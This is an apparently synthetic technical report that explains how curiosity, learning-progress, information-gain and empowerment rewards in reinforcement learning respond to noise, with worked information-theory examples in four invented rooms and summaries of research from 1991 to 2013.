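# How curiosity, empowerment and path-entropy objectives treat noise, and whether they share one drive to keep options open

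## Noise, control and variety: the quantities behind the question

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation is a reward that an agent computes for itself. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a game-playing program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, a designer supplies the reward, for example points in a game or a bonus for reaching the end of a maze. This works badly when rewards are rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent must make a long, specific series of moves before it earns anything, and random play almost never gets that far. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) compares an intrinsically motivated agent to a student who does mathematics homework out of interest rather than for the grade.

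Researchers have proposed many rewards of this kind. Curiosity objectives reward the agent for surprise or novelty. Empowerment rewards it for being able to influence what it will later observe, and path-entropy objectives reward it for having a wide variety of possible futures. They differ most clearly where the world is random.

An agent with a simple curiosity reward, equal to its prediction error, will stay in front of a television that shows only static, because the static never becomes predictable and the reward never runs out. An agent rewarded for empowerment will leave, because nothing it does there changes what it sees. Either agent could be said to keep its options open, if "options" means everything that might happen for the first agent and only what it can bring about for the second.

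The phrase "keep your options open" comes from work on empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, argued that a highly empowered state is a good place to wait when a goal may turn up later. One of their examples was a pole hinged to a cart. It is easy to let an upright pole drop to the right, and much harder to get a fallen pole upright again. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, gave the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Whether "keeping options open" also describes the agent at the television depends on what counts as an option, and information theory offers a way to define that exactly.

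### Measuring a single step

An agent in some state takes an action, and the world moves to a next state. The usual model of this loop is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A denotes the action and S' the next state. The current state is fixed throughout this section, so it does not appear in the formulas.

In a second reading of the loop, which Aubret and colleagues trace to the first work on empowerment, an action is a signal that the agent sends into the world, and the observation that follows is the signal it gets back. The world is then a communication channel, possibly an unreliable one, so Salge and colleagues could use existing measures from the information theory that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. They measure what the agent's sensors register, which may be less than the full state. This distinction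 makes no difference in the small worlds here, because the agent sees the whole state.

**Entropy** is the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it, or equally the average surprise on observing it:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 2 bits. An agent that always takes the same action has an action entropy of 0, however many actions are available to it.

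**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty that remains about one quantity once another is known:

H(S'|A) = −Σ p(a) Σ p(s'|a) log₂ p(s'|a)

An agent sets a lamp's faulty switch to on or off with equal probability, and one time in a hundred the lamp does the opposite. Anyone who knows the switch position is nearly sure whether the lamp is on, with 0.081 bits of uncertainty left.

**Mutual information** is the difference between those two uncertainties, the amount that knowing the action tells about the outcome:

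I(A;S') = H(S') − H(S'|A) = H(A) − H(A|S')

The two forms are always equal, so knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome by exactly as much as knowing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the action. For the faulty lamp, the mutual information is 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits. Mutual information differs from the fraction of times the switch works, which is 0.99 here. A lamp with no connection to the switch would agree with it half the time by luck, but their mutual information would be 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

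**Channel capacity** is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can reach:

C = max over p(a) of I(A;S')

Choosing every action equally often is not always best. Consider a panel with three buttons, where the first always leads to state 1 and the other two each lead to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. An agent that presses all three equally often gets 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. If it presses the first button half the time and splits the rest equally between the other two, it gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, which is the capacity. The second and third buttons do the same thing, so the panel has only two distinct options. In larger noisy worlds, researchers find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a probability for each action and repeatedly shifts weight towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average.

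Capacity depends only on the agent's situation, while mutual information also depends on what the agent does. If an agent always presses the same button, the mutual information is zero, but the panel's capacity doesn't change.

In a world without chance, each action has one certain outcome, so H(S'|A) is zero and, as Salge and colleagues show, capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The number of things that can happen next is then the same as the number of things the agent can bring about. The two differ only when there is noise, so the treatment of noise is a good place to look for differences between the objectives.

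### Splitting the variety of a step

The total variety in one step is the joint entropy H(A,S'), the uncertainty about the action and its outcome together. One can resolve this uncertainty by learning the action first and then the outcome given that action.

H(A,S') = H(A) + H(S'|A)

The second form of mutual information, rearranged, reads H(A) = H(A|S') + I(A;S'). Substituting it gives the split on which the rest depends:

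H(A,S') = H(A|S') + I(A;S') + H(S'|A)

H(A|S') is *untraceable choice*, the variety in the agent's actions that cannot be inferred from the outcome. I(A;S') is *control*, the information an action gives about its outcome. H(S'|A) is *noise*, the randomness in the outcome that remains when the state and action are known.

Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, draw the same split as two overlapping circles, one for the actions and one for what the sensors register afterwards. The overlap is control. They call the rest of the action circle "unperceivable actions" and the rest of the sensor circle "unactionable sensory information". They illustrate this with a robot in a grid world with a box. If the robot can push the box but cannot sense where the box is, its pushes are unperceivable. If it can see the box but cannot move it, whatever it learns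 about the box's position is unactionable.

Noise often makes an agent's choices untraceable, but untraceable choice can also occur without noise. Chen and Prokopenko model a magnet as a lattice of sites that each point up or down, and treat each site as an agent that can flip or stay put. Each site senses its energy, which depends on how many of its four neighbours point the same way. With three neighbours up and one down, flipping reverses the sign of the energy, and the channel from action to sensor carries 1 bit. With two up and two down, the energy is zero whether the site flips or not, so the channel carries no information. If the site flips half the time, this balanced case has 1 bit of untraceable choice, no control and, because chance plays no part in what the site senses, no noise.

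Klyubin and colleagues separated control from noise when they distinguished empowerment from earlier proposals. Empowerment counts information that the agent itself generates and injects into the world, while many other measures count information, or entropy, that arises anywhere in the system.

### Uncertainty that learning removes, and uncertainty that it does not

The entropies so far use the true probabilities of the world. A new agent does not know them, so some of its failures to predict come from ignorance. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses the standard terms for the two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about how the world works, and more experience can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or in the sensors, and would remain even with infinite data.

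An agent faces a panel of four buttons, each of which lights a different one of four lamps. It doesn't know the wiring and considers all 24 possibilities equally likely, so it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which lamp a button will light. After one press, it knows what that button does, and its uncertainty about any other button falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Pressing three different buttons reveals the whole wiring. If the agent instead watches a television that shows one of 16 pictures at random, its uncertainty about the next picture is 4 bits at the start and still 4 bits after a thousand pictures. An agent that only counts its prediction errors would at first find both the panel and the television unpredictable.

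The usual formula for separating the two kinds treats the unknown workings of the world as a hidden variable J. With Y for the thing to predict and D for the data so far, averaged over possible data,

H(Y|D) = H(Y|J,D) + I(J;Y|D)

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about Y that would remain if the agent knew J. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which is the part that learning J would remove. For the lamps, J is the wiring, and of the 2 bits of uncertainty, 0 are aleatoric and 2 are epistemic.

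The kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than the formula suggests. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can often find structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise, by tracking more variables. For example, a television that loops a very long tape is noise to an agent that remembers only one picture, but an agent that remembers the whole tape can predict it perfectly. Some randomness, such as radioactive decay, remains whatever the model. Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors that come from a model too simple for its data. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, some call these errors aleatoric because no amount of data removes them, while others reject that label because a better model would remove them. Noise as defined here also depends on the model, because it is the uncertainty that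 remains once the *state* is known. It shrinks if the description of the state includes more of what drives the outcome.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, found a different problem, which may be more serious for agents that explore. Young's construction has two places and a hidden coin that is tossed only once. Each observation at place 0 is a fresh coin toss, unrelated to the hidden coin, while an observation at place 1 shows the hidden coin. However much data is collected at place 0, the uncertainty about place 1 stays at exactly 1 bit, but a single observation at place 1 removes it. That bit is entirely epistemic by the formula above, but not epistemic at all by the textbook definition, which covers only the uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove. Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and the available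 ways of collecting data.

The point applies directly to an agent, because it chooses its own data by moving about. An agent that never leaves the television can stay ignorant of the next room indefinitely, even though a single visit would end that ignorance. Occasional visits help. In a version of the construction where place 1 is itself slightly noisy, Young shows that if a share η of the data comes from there, the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. An agent also cannot rely on disagreement among separately trained models, the usual measure of its ignorance, because Young proves that under some training conditions this disagreement falls to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays positive.

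### Four rooms

The later comparisons all use the same example of four rooms, which was invented for this report. Each room has four buttons, and the agent presses each with equal probability, so H(A) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits in every room. The agent knows how each room works, and no further fact about a room would predict any random outcomes, so all the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

In the **control room**, which is the lamp panel after the agent has learned the wiring, each button leads to its own state. The four outcomes are equally likely, so H(S') = 2 bits, and the button determines which one occurs, so the noise is 0. Control is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 bits, and untraceable choice is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

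The **noise room** represents the television. Whichever button the agent presses, the next state is drawn uniformly at random from 16 states. H(S') is therefore log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Knowing the button does not lower it, so the noise is also 4 bits and control is 4 − 4 = 0. All 2 bits of the agent's choice are untraceable, because the next state does not reveal which button was pressed.

In the **harmless-noise room**, each button leads to one of two states with equal probability, and no other button leads to either of them. This is like adding a ceiling light to the control room that is on or off at random. The agent still chooses where it ends up, but it has no influence over the light. There are eight equally likely outcomes, so H(S') = 3 bits. Once the button is known, two equally likely outcomes remain, so the noise is 1 bit and control is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Untraceable choice is 0 because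 the outcome is always enough to identify the button the agent pressed.

The **slip room** has the control room's wiring and an unreliable panel. Half the time a random button replaces the one the agent chose. The replacement can happen to be the chosen button, so the intended state comes up with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 and each of the other three with probability 1/8. The noise is

5/8 × log₂(8/5) + 3 × 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.424 + 1.125 = 1.549 bits

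All four states remain equally likely overall, so H(S') = 2 bits and control is 2 − 1.549 = 0.451 bits. Untraceable choice is 2 − 0.451 = 1.549 bits.

| Room | Untraceable choice | Control | Noise | Total variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise room | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Harmless-noise room | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slip room | 1.549 | 0.451 | 1.549 | 3.549 |

In the slip room, the agent keeps less than half of its 2 bits of control, even though the panel works on half of the presses, because the agent can't tell which outcomes came from slips. If a bell rang at every slip, the agent could discard those outcomes and rely on the rest, and it would keep half of the 2 bits.

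Noise reduces the agent's control in the slip room but not in the harmless-noise room. Control is H(S') minus H(S'|A). The random ceiling light adds 1 bit to both terms, so their difference does not change. The slips add 1.549 bits to H(S'|A) and nothing to H(S'), because they only shuffle states that the agent could already reach. Randomness reduces control when it makes the outcomes of different actions overlap, so the amount of noise alone does not determine how much control the agent loses.

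### Noise that is always there, and noise the agent switches on

In each of the four rooms, every button comes with the same amount of noise, but in other environments the amount can depend on the button. Hou and colleagues distinguish state noise, such as a television that is already on, from action-triggered noise, such as a television that the agent turns on with a remote control. In their formal version, the next observation is a predictable part plus a random term unrelated to how the environment works. As the random term grows, it swamps the part the agent could learn from.

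A room with a remote is the control room with one button changed. Three buttons still lead to their own states, but the fourth turns on a television that shows one of 16 pictures at random. If the agent presses all four equally often, the noise averages 1/4 × 4 = 1 bit. Each outcome can come from only one button, so control is 2 bits and untraceable choice is 0. These averages are the same as in the harmless-noise room, so they can't be used to tell the two rooms apart.

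The two rooms differ once the agent changes how often it takes each action. In the harmless-noise room, the noise is 1 bit whatever the agent does. In the room with the remote, an agent that always presses it gets 4 bits of noise and no control, because it makes no choice for the outcome to reflect. An agent that never presses it gets no noise and log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of control. Since the agent determines how much noise it gets, a reward that rises with noise, even by accident, can teach it to keep pressing. An agent in a corridor with a door to each of the four rooms can also choose how much noise it gets, although the noise behind each door is always on.

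## 1991 to 2007: curiosity as prediction error, and the first answers to noise

Prediction-error curiosity goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's work at the Technical University of Munich around 1990. He was training neural networks in pairs. A controller network chose actions, and a model network learned to predict what the controller would sense next. The controller learned through the model's predictions, so a gap in the model could mislead it. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes one way the pair could get stuck, which Schmidhuber called deadlock. The controller repeats an action that looks best according to an imperfect model, so the model never learns what the other actions would have done. One remedy was to vary the actions randomly. The more sophisticated one was to give the controller extra reward whenever the model's predictions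 were wrong.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, presented a system with this reward. It repeats four steps:

1. The controller chooses an action.
2. The model takes the current input and the action, and predicts the next input.
3. The next input arrives, and the size of the mismatch sets the curiosity reward.
4. The model adjusts to predict better, and the controller adjusts to earn more.

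The model also had an extra output that learned to estimate the model's error, and the controller looked for actions that would raise this output. This led the controller to situations that the model predicted badly, and each visit gave the model a chance to improve. As the errors shrank, so did the reward. The controller then got "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and turned to parts of the world that the model still couldn't predict.

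### The floor under prediction error

Boredom sets in only if the errors shrink. Schmidhuber pointed out in a second 1991 paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, that a controller in a partly random world will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because it keeps earning reward there although the model can't be expected to improve. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), he wrote that the first design had "implicitly and optimistically" assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

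Measuring the error in bits shows how much reward remains. Suppose the model gives each possible next state a probability q(s'|a). Its log loss is −log₂ q(s'|a) for the state that actually occurs, so the loss is large when the model thought that state unlikely. The average is

expected log loss = H(S'|A) + Σ p(a) D(p‖q)

where D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for that action are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Training can remove the second term, but it can't touch the first, which is the noise.

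In the four rooms, an untrained model might give equal probability to every state the room can produce. A perfect model gives the true probabilities for each button.

| Room | Error, untrained model | Error, perfect model | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise room | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless-noise room | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Slip room | 2 | 1.549 | 0.451 |

An agent that has learned all four rooms will therefore choose the noise room, where each press yields 4 bits of reward forever. The control room yields nothing. In the room with the remote, the three ordinary buttons eventually yield nothing and the remote yields 4 bits, so the agent keeps pressing the remote.

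In each room, the fall in error equals the agent's control, because the untrained model already has the right overall frequencies, so its error falls from H(S') to H(S'|A). The two aren't equal in general. If the television showed one picture more often than the others, a model could learn this, and its error would fall even though the agent controls nothing.

Schmidhuber's error measures were distances between numbers, such as the squared difference. The lowest average squared error a predictor can reach is the variance of the outcome, which depends on units as well as on chance. A fair coin that produces 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25, and one that produces 0 or 100 has a variance of 2,500. Both have 1 bit of noise, but an agent rewarded for squared error would strongly prefer the second.

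Errors can also persist because the predictor is too weak or the agent can't see enough. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that runs fast into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The laws of mechanics determine the bounce, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it.

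Even so, Oudeyer and colleagues noted that error-based rewards had worked well when the relationship to learn was deterministic and the noise was uniform. Uniform noise adds the same amount of error everywhere, so the largest errors still occur where the model has more to learn. Error-based rewards become unreliable when some places are noisier than others, as they are for most real robots.

### Rewarding improvement instead of error

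Schmidhuber's solution was to reward the controller when the model's predictions improved. The second 1991 paper defines curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of how the environment reacts. Training should avoid both what the model already predicts well and what it is unlikely to get better at predicting.

To track whether the model was improving, Schmidhuber added a confidence module, which learns how large the model's error tends to be for each input and action. After every step, both the model and the confidence module adjust. The reward is the resulting fall in expected error, so it is negative if the expected error rises. The controller tries to maximise the sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less.

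The lamp panel, with its wiring still unknown, shows the difference. The agent tries a new button each time. Its error below is its average uncertainty, in bits, about which lamp a randomly chosen button will light. After one press, three of the four buttons are still uncertain, so the average is 3/4 × 1.585 = 1.189 bits. In the noise room, the agent already treats the 16 pictures as equally likely.

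| Presses so far | Panel: error | Panel: improvement | Noise room: error | Noise room: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 4 | – |
| 1 | 1.189 | 0.811 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.689 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A prediction-error reward is higher in the noise room from the start, and the gap widens as the agent learns the panel. A reward for improvement is higher at the panel until the agent has learned it.

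Schmidhuber also proposed a version without a confidence module. A separate network learns the average change that training makes to the model's output for each input, and the reward is the absolute size of that average. Random outcomes push the model's output in different directions, so their effects tend to cancel. Averaging the absolute sizes of the changes instead would reward noise again, because every random outcome moves the model a little.

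He tested the improvement reward in a simulated two-dimensional world with 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were random and others were deterministic. He measured how well the model predicted the deterministic ones. The curious agent's error fell up to 10 times faster than that of an agent that explored at random, because it soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. This is good evidence that the reward can help an agent find learnable states among noisy ones. But he didn't compare it with the earlier prediction-error reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error.

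### Information gain

The improvement reward has a Bayesian counterpart, *information gain*, which is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Statisticians had already used it to choose experiments, and Schmidhuber described his 1991 system as an attempt to maximise it within the limits of its networks. It is the epistemic term from the previous section, where J stands for the unknown workings of the world:

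I(J;Y|D) = H(Y|D) − H(Y|J,D)

Under log loss, H(Y|D) is the agent's expected prediction-error reward. Information gain subtracts the aleatoric part, H(Y|J,D), so the agent gets no reward for noise. Information gain also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs about J after the observation and its beliefs before.

For the lamp panel, the first three new buttons give 2, 1.585 and 1 bits of information, and the fourth gives none. These add up to log₂ 24 = 4.585 bits, the agent's initial uncertainty about the wiring. The totals differ from those in the table because information gain measures what the agent learns about the entire wiring, while the table averages its uncertainty over single buttons.

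In the noise room, each picture brings 4 bits of surprise, but an agent that knows the frequencies has no belief to revise, so its information gain is 0. If an agent starts out considering every possible set of frequencies equally likely, its expected information gain from the first picture is 0.565 bits. After a thousand pictures, the expected gain from the next one is only about 0.01 bits, and it keeps falling towards zero.

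Information gain is hard to compute outside small examples like these. According to Oudeyer and colleagues, the statistical methods typically assume independent, normally distributed noise, which a robot in an ordinary room can't rely on. They also knew of no efficient way to apply the methods in continuous spaces, and even discrete spaces required a lot of computation.

### A robot that tracks its progress by region

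Oudeyer and colleagues wanted a reward that would work on a physical robot. They drew on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who had observed that people find situations of intermediate novelty the most rewarding. A robot rewarded for learning progress can find these situations without a preset level of novelty, because it makes little progress on what it already knows or can't yet learn.

The simplest measure of progress compares a robot's recent errors with its earlier ones, whatever it was doing at the time. This measure fails as soon as the robot has more than one activity. When an agent walks from the noise room into a control room it has already learned, its error drops from 4 bits to 0. That is twice the total reduction in error available from learning the control room, but the agent has learned nothing by moving. Oudeyer and colleagues warned that rewards of this kind would make a robot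 keep switching activities instead of practising any of them.

Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within similar situations. The robot stores each experience as what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds too many, the system splits it in two at some value of a sensor or motor setting, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as alike as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.

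To measure progress, the system averages about 25 recent errors in the region and subtracts this from the same average taken 15 predictions earlier. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected progress. In these experiments it planned only one step ahead, because Oudeyer and colleagues wanted to study the progress measure without the complications of long-term planning.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues tried the system on a simple simulated robot and then on a physical one, placed on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. The physical robot had ready-made movements such as biting and bashing. It first spent its time on situations that were easy to learn, then gradually moved to harder ones, and it avoided situations where there was nothing to learn. In *The Playground Experiment*, they stressed that nobody had designed this sequence by hand.

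### Why progress is hard to measure

Learning progress is a small difference between two noisy averages. Suppose an agent has a perfect model of the slip room. Its surprise is 0.678 bits when the intended state comes up, which happens 5/8 of the time, and 3 bits otherwise. If the agent measures progress over the windows that Oudeyer and colleagues used, the difference between the averages will fluctuate around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.24 bits. That is more than half of the 0.451 bits there was to learn in the room. Averaging over longer windows would reduce the fluctuations, but the agent would then be slower to notice that it had started or stopped learning.

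The measure also depends on how the model learns. Oudeyer and colleagues objected that Schmidhuber's comparison of prediction error just before and just after a single experience only works for a model that learns slowly. A model that memorises each example will reproduce the latest television picture perfectly, so its error on that picture drops to zero. The agent would record a large improvement even though the next picture is just as unpredictable as before.

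Even a careful learner can seem to make progress on noise. For example, an agent might estimate how often each of the 16 pictures appears by counting, starting each count at one. After the first picture, it gives that picture a probability of 2/17 and every other picture 1/17. The true probabilities are still equal, so its expected error rises from 4 bits to 4.025. Over a long run the counts even out and the error returns to 4 bits, which registers as progress even though the agent has only undone its own mistake.

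An ideal measure would have none of these faults, and the reward would fall to zero in the noise room. Once the agent knows the wiring, the improvement reward and information gain are also zero in the control room, although the agent can still choose which of four lamps to light. Once the agent has learned all four rooms, prediction error is higher in the noisier ones, while ideal learning progress is 0 in all of them. An agent rewarded only for learning progress would then have no reason to prefer the room where its buttons work to the room where they do nothing.

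## 2005 to 2013: empowerment, which counts only the variety an agent controls

Empowerment gives an agent a lasting reason to prefer the room where its buttons work. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one measure to guide any animal or robot with no particular goal. They noticed that many things animals and people strive for give them more options. High status gives a chimpanzee a greater choice of mates, and money lets a person take part in more activities. Other things being equal, a player of the board game Othello should prefer positions with more legal moves.

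Several moves may have the same result, so counting moves isn't enough. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) mentions two forerunners. Heinz von Foerster resolved to act "always so as to increase the total number of choices", while Oesterreich argued that different actions should lead to perceivably different outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues built Oesterreich's condition into their measure. They wrote that an agent has no control over the world if it can take a hundred different actions but always perceives the same result.

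Empowerment, written E, is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to what it senses afterwards. Few actions make much difference within a single step, so Klyubin and colleagues also defined an n-step version. The agent carries out a sequence of n actions, and only the sensor reading at the end counts:

Eₙ = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ; Sₙ)

The calculation treats each sequence of actions as a single action. With four buttons, there are 4 sequences of length one but more than a million of length ten, so the amount of computation grows quickly as the horizon lengthens.

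In a world without chance, it is enough to count the distinguishable end states. With noise, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum as follows:

1. Give every action (or sequence) the same probability.
2. For each action, compute d(a) = Σ p(s'|a) log₂ [p(s'|a) / p(s')], where p(s') is the mix of outcomes under the current probabilities. An action scores highly if its outcomes stand out from the mix.
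3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat until the average of d(a) stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

The panel with one reliable button and two interchangeable ones needs only one round. At equal probabilities, the reliable button scores 1.585 bits and the others score 0.585 each, for an average of 0.918. Step 3 then changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Every button now scores exactly 1 bit, so the probabilities stop changing.

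### Boxes, mazes and a pole on a cart

Klyubin and colleagues first tried the measure on an endless grid, where an agent could stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box. A fixed box blocked some paths and lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could end in the same cell with the box in different positions. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was again 5.93 bits everywhere.

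In a walled maze of 10 by 10 cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, equivalent to 11 to 46 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment tended to be close, on average, to all the others, so an agent could find a central place by looking only a few steps ahead. But if the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach all 100 cells from anywhere, every cell has an empowerment of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes between them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". A similar problem arises if the sensors record every action the agent has taken. In the noise room, a display of the last button pressed would raise empowerment from 0 to 2 bits without giving the agent any more influence over the pictures.

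In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues applied empowerment to a pole hinged to a cart. At each step the agent pushed the cart one way or the other with a force of 10 newtons, and after ten pushes it read the pole's angle, sorted into 101 bins. For every starting position, they simulated all 1,024 sequences of pushes from 625 slightly different starting states. These differences acted as noise, since the same pushes could end in different bins. Beyond a critical starting angle, empowerment dropped to zero because the pole fell whatever the agent did. For a pole that started at rest, empowerment was highest when the pole was upright.

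Empowerment assigns a value to each state, so an agent also needs a rule for moving between states. The usual rule is greedy. For each action, the agent averages the empowerment of the states that might follow,

expected empowerment of a = Σ p(s'|a) E(s')

and takes the action with the highest average. Klyubin and colleagues gave the cart this rule and no instruction to balance anything, and the agent kept the pole upright. A few states had slightly more empowerment than the upright position, by 0.07 bits. In these the pole leaned to one side while already swinging back up. The agent could not bring them about with its own pushes, so it settled for balancing.

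The balancing agent also shows that an agent can have high empowerment without varying its actions. Its empowerment is close to the maximum, even though its rule normally picks one push for each state, so its pushes carry no information once the state is known. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives the action probabilities that make the best use of the channel, but a greedy agent doesn't have to follow them. Later agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle are instead rewarded for the variety they actually produce.

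Greedy agents can also get stuck. In a maze, an agent that reaches a cell with more empowerment than the cells around it will stay there, even if a much better cell is further away. Salge and colleagues found this less of a problem with a swinging pendulum, because it can't stay still in most positions and its motion carries it through states of low empowerment to better ones.

### Noise that costs nothing

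In all four rooms, pressing the buttons equally often is already the best way to send information, so empowerment equals the control calculated earlier.

| Room | Noise | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | 0 | 2 |
| Noise room | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless-noise room | 1 | 2 |
| Slip room | 1.549 | 0.451 |

Empowerment, like control, falls only when noise makes the outcomes of different actions hard to tell apart. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) likewise ties it to the agent's intentional control, not to the diversity that chance adds. A greedy agent would therefore be indifferent between the harmless-noise room and the control room, even though the first is noisier. This example contradicts the common summary of empowerment as a drive to avoid noise. Klyubin and colleagues encouraged that reading in a second paper of 2005, in which they advised an agent to seek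 the parts of the world where the channel from its actions to its sensors is less noisy.

A source of noise can add to empowerment. In the room with the remote, the three ordinary buttons alone would give the agent 1.585 bits. The remote raises this to 2 bits, because any picture on the television reveals that the agent pressed the remote. The television counts as one more option, as a fourth lamp would. But the agent won't necessarily press the remote. A greedy agent compares the states that each button leads to, so it will leave the remote alone if the buttons stop working while the television is on.

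The corridor with a door to each room shows how this adds up over two steps. The agent picks a door and then a button, and the final state always reveals which room it is in. When the outcomes of several channels never overlap, each channel contributes 2 to the power of its capacity to the number of options:

E₂ = log₂(2² + 2⁰ + 2² + 2^0.451) = log₂ 10.37 = 3.37 bits

The control room and the harmless-noise room contribute four options each, and the slip room contributes about 1.37. The noise room has 16 pictures but contributes only one option, the same as a room with a single state, because the agent can choose to go there but can't choose what happens next.

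Noise plays a further part when actions and sensors vary continuously. If an agent can set a dial to any real number and read the result back perfectly, it can send unlimited information with one turn, and its empowerment is infinite. Noise makes the value finite by limiting how finely the agent can tell settings apart. For a single dial with normally distributed noise, the capacity is

E = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

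where P is the greatest allowed variance of the agent's signal and N is the variance of the noise. With P = 15 and N = 1, empowerment is 2 bits. Raising the noise to N = 5 halves it to 1 bit. Noise on a separate reading, unrelated to both the dial and its own noise, changes nothing, just as the ceiling light does in the harmless-noise room.

Because only the ratio matters here, a stronger motor can make up for more noise, and it can also change which states the agent prefers. In simulations by Salge and colleagues, a pendulum with a weak motor swung up and stayed upright. With a strong motor, under some settings, it rested at the bottom because it had enough force to reach the other positions from there.

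### Keeping away from an unpredictable neighbour

Fast methods for calculating empowerment in continuous worlds at first assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, so an agent had no reason to avoid noisier places. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) removed this assumption and used other agents as the source of noise.

They simulated two disc-shaped agents on a flat surface. At each step, an agent could turn by up to 45 degrees either way before accelerating, and if the two collided they bounced apart. The first agent started on the north-east heading that, from some positions, would take it into the second. The researchers compared three versions of the second agent:

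- An *unpredictable* one turned at random at every step.
- A *predictable* one moved in a straight line, and the first agent's model included this.
- An *immovable* one stayed where it was.

For many starting positions, they computed the first agent's four-step empowerment over its final position and velocity. They allowed five turning angles per step, which gave 625 sequences, and ran each one 10 times.

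When a collision was possible but not certain, the first agent's empowerment fell substantially if the second agent was unpredictable, much less if it was predictable, and only slightly if it was immovable. A collision with a predictable agent still blocks some routes, but the first agent knows where it will end up. Salge and colleagues concluded that the main loss came from the second agent's unpredictability rather than the collision itself.

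They then let the first agent move greedily. Most of its paths ran into the predictable neighbour, but only three ran into the unpredictable one. The collision counts are weaker evidence than the empowerment values, because a neighbour that turns at random may wander out of the way by itself. The empowerment values were calculated from matching starting positions and directly measure what the first agent stood to lose.

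Contact sometimes raised empowerment. In some positions where the two agents started out overlapping, the first agent had higher empowerment because the bounce gave it extra speed and it could partly choose where that speed took it. The gain was smaller with the unpredictable neighbour, whose movements made the result of the bounce harder to predict. The agent's preferences therefore depend on whether an encounter extends its reach enough to offset the loss of accuracy.

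The loss also depends on what the agent knows. Salge and colleagues imagined a robot walking down a crowded Oxford Street in London. If the robot could predict how a particular person would move, it could pass close by without losing much empowerment. Even if that person's movements were predetermined, the robot would lose more empowerment if its own model predicted them poorly.

An agent that calculates empowerment from an incomplete model will therefore count its own ignorance as noise. On the lamp panel with unknown wiring, for example, the agent at first thinks every button is equally likely to light any of the four lamps, so the buttons are interchangeable in its model. Suppose the agent tries a new button each time.

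| Presses so far | Panel: empowerment in the agent's model | Noise room: empowerment in the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

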